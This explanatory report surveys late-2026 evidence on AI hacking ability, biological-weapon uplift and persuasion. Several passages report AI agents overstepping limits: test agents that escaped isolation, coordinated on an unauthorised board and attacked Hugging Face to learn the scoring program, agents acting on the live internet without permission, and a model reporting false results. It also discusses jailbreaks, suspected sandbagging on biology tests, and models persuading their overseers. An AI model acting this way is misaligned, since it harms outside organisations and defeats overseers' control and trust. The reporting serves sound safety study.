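Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, gave the agency's view in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, because many are less well protected than Zero Energy. But he warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also saw no evidence that a model could avoid detection by a capable security team. That is reasonable, since the test had no defenders, although detecting an attack helps only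 if somebody responds in time.

### Flaws in real software

Other tests use real programs instead of simulated companies. A zero-day is a flaw that a program's makers don't know about, so named because they have had no days to fix it. Finding zero-days is better evidence of skill than exploiting published flaws, because the model can't have read about an undiscovered flaw during training.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement, according to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* describes harder trials, in which expert testers ran the model against a browser and an operating system with extra protections. The model got past the browser's protections and ran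 commands on the computer itself. On the operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control. In a separate test, it found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and used them in an attack.

The security company Irregular found similar progress in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Its successful runs also cost much less than Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in products people use.

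Hacking involves several skills, and AI models are better at some than others. XBOW, a company that looks for weaknesses in its clients' systems, had ten experts test Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The model was exceptionally good at reading source code, the instructions programmers write to build software. It missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code.

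Yet the model's results suffered more when it lost access to the running system than when it lost the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. Many other flaws appear only when someone has configured a program badly, or when two individually safe parts interact.

Mythos Preview was weaker at tasks that required judgement. XBOW rated it good or excellent at finding flaws, but only fair at working out which threats matter to a system and mediocre at judging whether a command was safe. XBOW called its answers on that last task "Technically right, practically wrong". Even at finding flaws, a GPT-5.5 system given more time often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money. Newer models may have different weaknesses.

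### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its programming tool, Claude Code, had been used by a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Claude also reported false results, such as login details that did not work. The figures are Anthropic's own, but they suggest that AI was already saving skilled attackers a lot of work while the best models still failed many of AISI's tests.

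Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents (models that act through software tools) took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a target no person had chosen. They were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a hacking test run by OpenAI. METR, which published an investigation in August, found that the agents in the test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that the attackers seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

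Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The incident partly answers the objection that tests like Zero Energy have no defenders, because the attack was on a real company's systems. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra was not involved, so models less capable than the ones that solved Zero Energy could already do this. But the attack used hundreds of agents working together, with far more resources than a single model has in an ordinary test.

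On 28 July, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of these ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the others used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets without permission more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models. This finding is a reason for caution about OpenAI's own decoy test, in which Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems.

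In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack disabled several online systems at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Millions of people could not manage their benefits online for days, and by early December the government had not named the attacker, according to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026). Nobody outside the investigation can say whether the attack would have been possible without AI, because they don't know who did it or what the AI contributed.

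National statistics can't settle that either. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Those totals include attacks with and without AI. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

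This fits the view of Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, who argued in a speech on 3 November that AI had made it possible to find and exploit old weaknesses on an enormous scale, but had not created new ways to attack. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* also reported the NCSC's forecast that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malicious software was highly likely to hit the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. Four weeks after Horne's speech, AISI described models devising new techniques in Zero Energy. Both can be true, since real attackers have little reason to invent new techniques while old weaknesses still work.

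### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 companies, and the partners in its Project Glasswing used the model to look for flaws in software. Logan Graham, who works for Anthropic, the model's developer, said that within a few weeks the partners had found many thousands of flaws they estimated to be serious or critical, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. Finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. On a smaller scale, AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

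Defenders have some advantages. They can both give a model their private source code and let it examine the running system openly, and XBOW's results suggest that this combination is the most productive. When a company restricts a powerful model to trusted users, defenders can also start using it before most attackers do.

That head start is short. Anyone can download and run open-weight models and permanently remove their safeguards. AISI tested two such models in mid-2026. The better one, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. A long run on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra in 2027. The gap could widen again, because AISI measured it before any open model had matched the large gains of spring 2026.

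Until then, attackers who want to use the strongest models must get past their safeguards. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore complied about a fifth as often as Sol, but an attacker can keep trying after a refusal. For every system it had tested by December 2025, AISI had found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request.

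Attackers also benefit because organisations are slow to fix flaws. An attacker needs only one weakness that works, while a defender has to find out which of thousands matter, write the fixes and install them without breaking anything. Haigh advised organisations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems they can no longer update. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Many organisations have failed to follow it for years, and that failure is much more dangerous when a model can search their networks for a few hundred dollars.

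Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, predicted in October 2025 that organisations able to use AI for defence would do well and that a whole swathe of the economy would suffer. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* also reported his view that the eventual result would be "a far better situation". His near-term prediction has held up better than his long-term one, which nobody can check yet. AISI's published ranges measure attacks on networks with no active defenders, so they can't show whether attackers or defenders would win if both used the same model. For the next year or two, attackers probably have the advantage against organisations with old systems and few security staff.

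## Has help with biological and chemical weapons grown as fast?

AI's knowledge of biology was at first ahead of its hacking ability. In early 2024, the best models AISI had tested overtook biologists with doctorates on written questions, while models could complete only about one in ten apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2026, hacking was ahead in practice. Two models had taken over a well-protected simulated network without help, while the largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory had found no significant benefit from AI.

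Whether AI's help with biology has kept up depends on what researchers measure. They can test what a model knows, the instructions people write with its help, the biological work it does on a computer, or what people achieve with it in a laboratory. The evidence that AI helps gets weaker as the tests get closer to laboratory work.

### Knowledge

The best-known test in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio published in 2025. Each question describes a problem with a virology lab experiment and asks which of several factors matter. In the version that the AI company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions need a picture.

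Expert virologists score only 21.6%, partly because SecureBio made the questions difficult on purpose. In a real laboratory, a virologist can look at the cells again, ask a colleague or repeat the experiment, so the score doesn't measure how often their own experiments fail. The pictures don't seem to make the test harder for experts, who score about the same (21.1%) on the questions without any.

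Models caught up with expert virologists before SecureBio published its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk published in December 2025, SecureBio's Bryce Cai said that GPT-4o had matched the median virologist, even though the virologists answered questions in their own narrow specialities. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, about a year before the VCT was published, but updated the model several times, so the date of the match is approximate. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every individual expert on all four knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

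AISI's own tests give clearer dates:

| Task | Experts' score | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
| Advice on laboratory problems, from text | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Advice on laboratory problems, from text and images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 |

Models in 2022 answered roughly 23% of the biology questions correctly, a score about 40% lower than the experts'. By 2025, the best answered roughly 61%, about 60% higher than the experts. Models did less well relative to the experts in chemistry, where the experts averaged 48%, although AISI said chemistry was catching up quickly. Public testers have focused much less on chemistry than on biology, so it is hard to judge how fast models' ability to help with chemical weapons has grown.

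The most recent results are in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a new version that SecureBio made harder to answer with shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its score.

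SecureBio has three other private knowledge tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did modestly better than before on the human pathogens test, but worse on the molecular biology test and on World-Class Biology, which asks about things only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and were not a clear jump in biological capability.

Over the same five months, results on AISI's hardest cyber range went from no solves by GPT-5.6 Sol to a solve on every attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't show how many times faster hacking ability grew, but there was an obvious jump in hacking and none in SecureBio's knowledge tests.

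Models' scores on the same biology test are hard to compare because models refuse some of the questions. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which can overstate or understate a cautious model's ability, depending on which questions it refuses. In an earlier assessment of an unreleased OpenAI model, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its tests. Both outscored the new model on the questions they answered, but if those were the easier ones, the new model may be more capable. Scores that exclude refusals are also a poor guide to how much help an ordinary user could get, since the public versions of these models block many such questions.

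### Written protocols

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Writing one is harder than answering a question, because a single missing step can make it useless. AISI scores models' protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. AI models assign the scores, but AISI has had some protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores are realistic. AISI first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024. Models take seconds to write a protocol, compared with several hours for a human expert, and can adapt the instructions to the reader's level of knowledge.

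AISI also ran the study in which AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virus protocol by 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten people had succeeded with the internet alone, that interval would mean a success rate of 24% to 47% with AI.

The people in this study only had to write the instructions. Musheno pointed out for CSIS that the result is evidence about writing protocols, not about producing anything with them. A novice with a good protocol may still misread it, choose the wrong materials or fail to notice that an early step went wrong.

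### Biological work on a computer

Biologists now do much of their work on computers, where they design DNA, analyse data and run specialised software. This part of biology most resembles coding, and models have become good at it.

In 2025 AISI asked models to design plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the genetic sequences they needed in online databases, even from fairly general instructions, but they struggled to complete a design. They might, for instance, put the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still thought AI help could cut the work from weeks to days.

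SecureBio's newer tests are more demanding. In one, a model is given the scientific paper about a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool. The tools GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt reached 82% of the originals' performance on average. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, so at least one of its copies worked better than the original.

Progress here has been uneven too. SecureBio also tests whether a model can get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers' orders. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. With the full public safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request.

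The tools that models rebuild in such tests are biological design models, which learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and produce new sequences or predict shapes. Chatbots, by contrast, learn mainly from text and give advice in words. The most famous biological design model is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which helped earn its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. The models that generated the working bacteriophage genomes in 2026 also belong to this group. Epoch AI has built a database of 1,196 biological AI models.

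A chatbot might increase danger by bringing existing expertise to people who lack it, while a design model might do so by letting an expert make something that no expert could have made before. A chatbot's score on the VCT is therefore very weak evidence of the danger from design models.

This distinction is becoming less sharp because chatbots can now run the specialised tools. Cai said SecureBio had found that models were making tools like AlphaFold easier to use. SecureBio's biologists also tried a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and judged that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, which could serve good or harmful ends. They still had to make up for its weaknesses in judgement and perspective.

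### A trial with 153 novices

By mid-2025, AI companies were worried that their models' strong results on written tests would soon carry over to laboratory work. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its coming models to provide "novice uplift", which means helping people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help.

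A week after Fortune's report, a trial that could test this prediction began in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

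The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no scientific instruction. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their work did not know who had used AI.

The trial's main measure of success, registered before it began, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

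Too few people finished for this result to show that AI was useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was still large enough to rule out a very big effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did for writing protocols in AISI's study, about 19 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. A result of 19 would have made their success rate 3.8 times that of the other group, which is outside the trial's confidence interval for this ratio (0.24 to 2.62). The low end of AISI's range, 2.8 times the odds, would just fit within the interval. The two studies had different participants, models and tasks, but the comparison suggests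 that much of AI's advantage in writing protocols disappears when people have to carry them out.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

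The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a statistical method that estimates how probable each possible size of effect is. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data. The trial suggests that AI probably gave a modest benefit, though it may have given none.

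AISI has reported more favourable results from its own laboratory studies. It found that novices could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model caused the success, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no similar link in the cell-growing task.

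Participants in the trial also used models that are now old. GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August 2025, with about two weeks left, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger at most things. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with these newer models yet. The trial is good evidence about novices in the summer of 2025, but not about novices now. Because it tested only novices, it also can't show how much AI helps a trained scientist.

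### Physical obstacles

An AI model can do nearly all the work of hacking on a computer. Making a biological or chemical weapon also takes materials, hands-on skill and repeated tests, and AI helps much less with these.

The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build, so even its low completion rates may overstate how often someone starting from nothing would succeed. Participants also had difficulty choosing materials. Those with AI submitted their first requests sooner than those without it but were no more likely to request the right materials, partly because the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and supplies.

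DNA suppliers can also refuse to fill orders. Musheno described DNA order screening as a critical point at which a digital design becomes a physical object, and argued that the United States should extend its 2023 screening framework to cover public and private laboratories. An update to the framework was due in August 2025 but was still unfinished when CSIS published his analysis a year later.

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. One example is judging by eye whether cells look healthy. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show movements that text can only describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that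 it would have helped.

Tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than biologists assume, though. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Far fewer people completed the later tasks.

Biologists often have to make a design to find out whether it works, and finding one that does can take repeated tests. In the bacteriophage project, only about one in 19 of the synthesised genomes worked. Cells take days to grow, and a more capable model doesn't make them grow faster. In hacking, a failed attempt usually produces an error message within seconds, and the model can try something else.

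Laboratory robots may weaken these obstacles. SecureBio already tests whether models can write code for such robots, and a robot that follows instructions precisely would reduce the need for manual skill. Hong and colleagues cautioned that their results may not apply to people whose AI is connected to automated laboratory equipment. Such equipment would still need materials, and the cells would still take days to grow.

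### Why did GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores hardly move?

GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and its testers disagreed about how much better it was at biology. thezvi summarised their findings from OpenAI's safety report:

| Tester | Finding |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Slightly worse on tests for its High danger level, slightly better overall on tests for Critical |
| SecureBio | Some improvements and some declines |
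| Sequitur Research | Large improvements |
| Two outside experts | Weak overall at thinking up threats |

Eleven weeks is too short to show whether progress in biology has stalled. SecureBio's VCT scores don't suggest much of a slowdown, since they rose by about four points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and by about three between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, over almost equal periods. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports gains in other scientific work. The new model scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science and set a record on an index that includes interpreting real biological data. These claims come from a product launch, and neither test is about weapons, but they make a general plateau in scientific ability less likely.

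The tests could instead be close to saturation. Cai already considered many biology tests pretty much saturated in 2025. Even a score of 61% could be near the maximum if enough questions are ambiguous or have wrong official answers. Such flaws are hard to find in a test on which experts average 21.6%, because few people know enough to check the answers. Near the maximum, a slightly better model would score a little higher on some tests and a little lower on others, much as GPT-6.2 Astra did on SecureBio's tests. Sequitur could still have found large improvements if its tests left more room for them.

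Thezvi's preferred explanation is that the model detected it was being tested and held back, whether or not by conscious choice. He also saw possible signs of this in its answers to SecureBio and in some of AISI's work. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that this is at least technically possible. AISI reported in 2025 that models told to do badly on dangerous tasks could do so without doing worse on harmless ones, but it had no evidence of a model doing this unprompted.

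But a model hiding dangerous abilities would presumably hide its hacking skills too, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 runs. SecureBio also plotted VCT results for four versions of the model with different safeguards, and all scored between about 59% and 62%. If training the model to be cautious had lowered its scores, the versions should have differed more. Neither argument is conclusive, since a model might treat biology as a special case or hold back for reasons unrelated to its safeguards.

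Saturation fits the mixed results best, although nobody has demonstrated it. Sequitur's finding is the main reason not to treat the flat scores as reassuring, because a large improvement on one good test is enough to show that the improvement is real. OpenAI does not seem to be counting on a plateau, since it has begun preparing for a model that reaches its Critical level in biology.

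## Did persuasion arrive early?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He thought this might have some very strange results, as Lee reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023). His post did not define "superhuman". The word could mean that a model persuades people better than professionals do, or that it can convince almost anyone of almost anything, which no human can do.

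### What the experiments measure

In most persuasion experiments, people rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then have a text conversation with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and rate the statement again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved.

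The largest experiment of this kind had 19 models and 76,977 British participants, who discussed 707 issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much various changes added to the effect:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.50 |
| A second model chooses the replies of open-source models | 2.32 |
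| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A second model chooses the replies of leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, helped least. Conversation mattered more. Talking to GPT-4o moved people's views 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written. Some strategies that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Facts worked best, and each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

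Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. Across the whole experiment, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, though. When the researchers told another model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

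Telling models to use facts does not make all of them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same instructions with American participants. The instructions made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 clearly less so.

### Advertisements, debaters and canvassers

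Until early 2025, chatbots were only about as persuasive as political advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two Claude models with campaign videos and found that the chatbots were not consistently more persuasive. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison with newer models. These chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video.

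They credited the improvement to more capable models, but the instructions had also changed. The earlier chatbots had detailed guidance on listening and building rapport, and typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a conversation, compared with about 600 for the later ones. If the amount of information matters as much as the British results suggest, some of the gain may come from the new instructions.

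Skilled humans are a harder test than advertisements because they can respond to what people say. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people with human or AI persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026, without telling them which they had. The researchers came from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and averaged eight hours of paid research. The best performers won prizes of up to £1,000.

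| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two experiments, no individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average.

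The AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader gave them false information.

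A separate experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more. The canvassers' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the threefold difference is only a rough estimate. The canvassers also had to type, whereas canvassers usually talk to people in person.

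Most of the effect on attitudes later disappeared. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a September 2026 follow-up to the debater study, typically about ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

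### Why a laboratory effect may not become influence

A change in attitude may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting people to sign.

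This lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because all eight strategies in that experiment raised signing by similar amounts, so there was little difference to explain. The researchers also found that AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but mostly got signatures from people who already agreed. A campaign might therefore gain more from using AI to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents.

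A chatbot needs people's attention before it can persuade them, and in the experiments researchers paid for that attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to attract people with advertisements on Meta's platforms, spending about $200 for 55 conversations. When they offered people $1 to take part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement, but only 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

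From these trials and a similar calculation for paid survey participants, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison heavily favours the chatbot because it assumes that chatbots are as effective in real life as in the experiment, but that videos keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest guess from 12 experts. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the same calculation gives about $7 per voter for video. Newer chatbots are more persuasive, but that doesn't make people more willing to start a conversation with one about political issues such as tuition fees.

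Campaigns also need a way to reach people. Messaging services can block automated accounts, and paid survey sites are small. Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, has roughly 110,000 active American users. A campaign that reached all of them would gain only about 5,500 votes by the same estimate.

Distrust of AI may protect people less than they expect. Chatbots that identified themselves as AI were as persuasive as those that claimed to be human. But all the persuaders in the debater and canvasser experiments were strangers to their audience, so AI's advantage might not hold against a friend or a family doctor.

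Participants in all these experiments also heard only one side. In an election, the other side would reply, perhaps using the same model, and some of the effects would cancel out. We can't tell from these results how much would remain.

Hundreds of millions of people choose to use chatbots every week, so the companies that run popular ones don't have to buy attention. Some users ask about politics, and these conversations could shift opinions even without a campaign. In October 2025 Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may inadvertently reward manipulation. Most of these experiments measured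 the effect of a single conversation, so researchers still need to find out whether the effects of many conversations add up over months.

### Persuasion compared with fiction

Persuasion and fiction both depend on skill with language, but persuasion is easier to measure. A developer can compare a person's rating before and after a conversation, and train a model to increase the change. Readers can vote for the better of two stories, but the general readers in the prose experiment hardly agreed with each other, so their votes would be a much less consistent training signal.

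Researchers have been using such measurements for years. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a small model from 2022 that Mishra and colleagues trained with a reward for persuasiveness, politeness, emotion, coherence and not repeating itself. In the large British study, the second model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates. It had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. With its help, a small open-source model called Llama 3.1 8B improved from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest models therefore can't stop someone from building a persuasive chatbot.

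A measurable goal did not guarantee large gains. The same method hardly improved the leading companies' models, perhaps because the possible replies it chose from were too similar for the choice to matter. More thorough training might achieve more, since the method only selected replies and did not train the chatbot itself.

Persuasion also doesn't require originality. A good argument for higher taxes works as well on the thousandth voter as on the first, whereas a novel is weaker if its plot is the same as everyone else's. Models tend to give similar answers, but this is a much smaller handicap in persuasion than in fiction.

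### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of four categories in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023). OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that other measures would cover it, including limits on political campaigning and the Model Spec, a document on how models should behave. Under the latest version of the Model Spec, models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (October 2026). OpenAI says its current models do not fully follow this version.

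OpenAI has a reasonable case under its own criteria, which require harm to be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Opinions usually change gradually and can change back, and the finding that most of the persuasive effect fades within months supports this. An anonymous researcher also defended the decision, telling Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to test before a model's release.

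One critic told Fortune that the change was a mistake, and Thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a subject for further research. The harm from persuasion can also be hard to reverse after the persuasion wears off, since an election result stands even if voters change their minds again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that a model with harmful aims could persuade the people responsible for checking it. If a framework covers hacking partly because a model might escape monitoring, it arguably has the same reason to cover persuasion.

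Before a model's release, researchers can measure how much a conversation with it changes people's views, but not its effect on a whole society, so the argument that persuasion is hard to test is only partly right. OpenAI's old tests did not measure changes in people's views well. OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion based mainly on raters' opinions of how persuasive its messages were, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues pointed out that such opinions rarely match how much a message changes minds. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category while the British study, which measured the change directly, was still under way.

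### How far has the prediction held?

Altman was right if superhuman persuasion means beating expert humans in a short text conversation between strangers. The result at human speed doesn't refute this, because a campaign has no reason to slow its model down. But it does suggest that the models win by producing more claims, not by understanding people better. Their lead may therefore be smaller in speech, where nobody can take in 300 words in a second.

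OpenAI's original framework described its top danger level for persuasion as the ability to persuade almost anyone, and models are still far from that. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. This is impressive, but more than half still did not support the policy, and people can say they support it in a survey without having to act on it.

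Altman also seems to have been right so far that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence. Models can out-persuade champion debaters, but in late 2026 they could not meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office work, so they are not superhuman in general. Whether persuasion came "well before" general intelligence depends on when the latter arrives.

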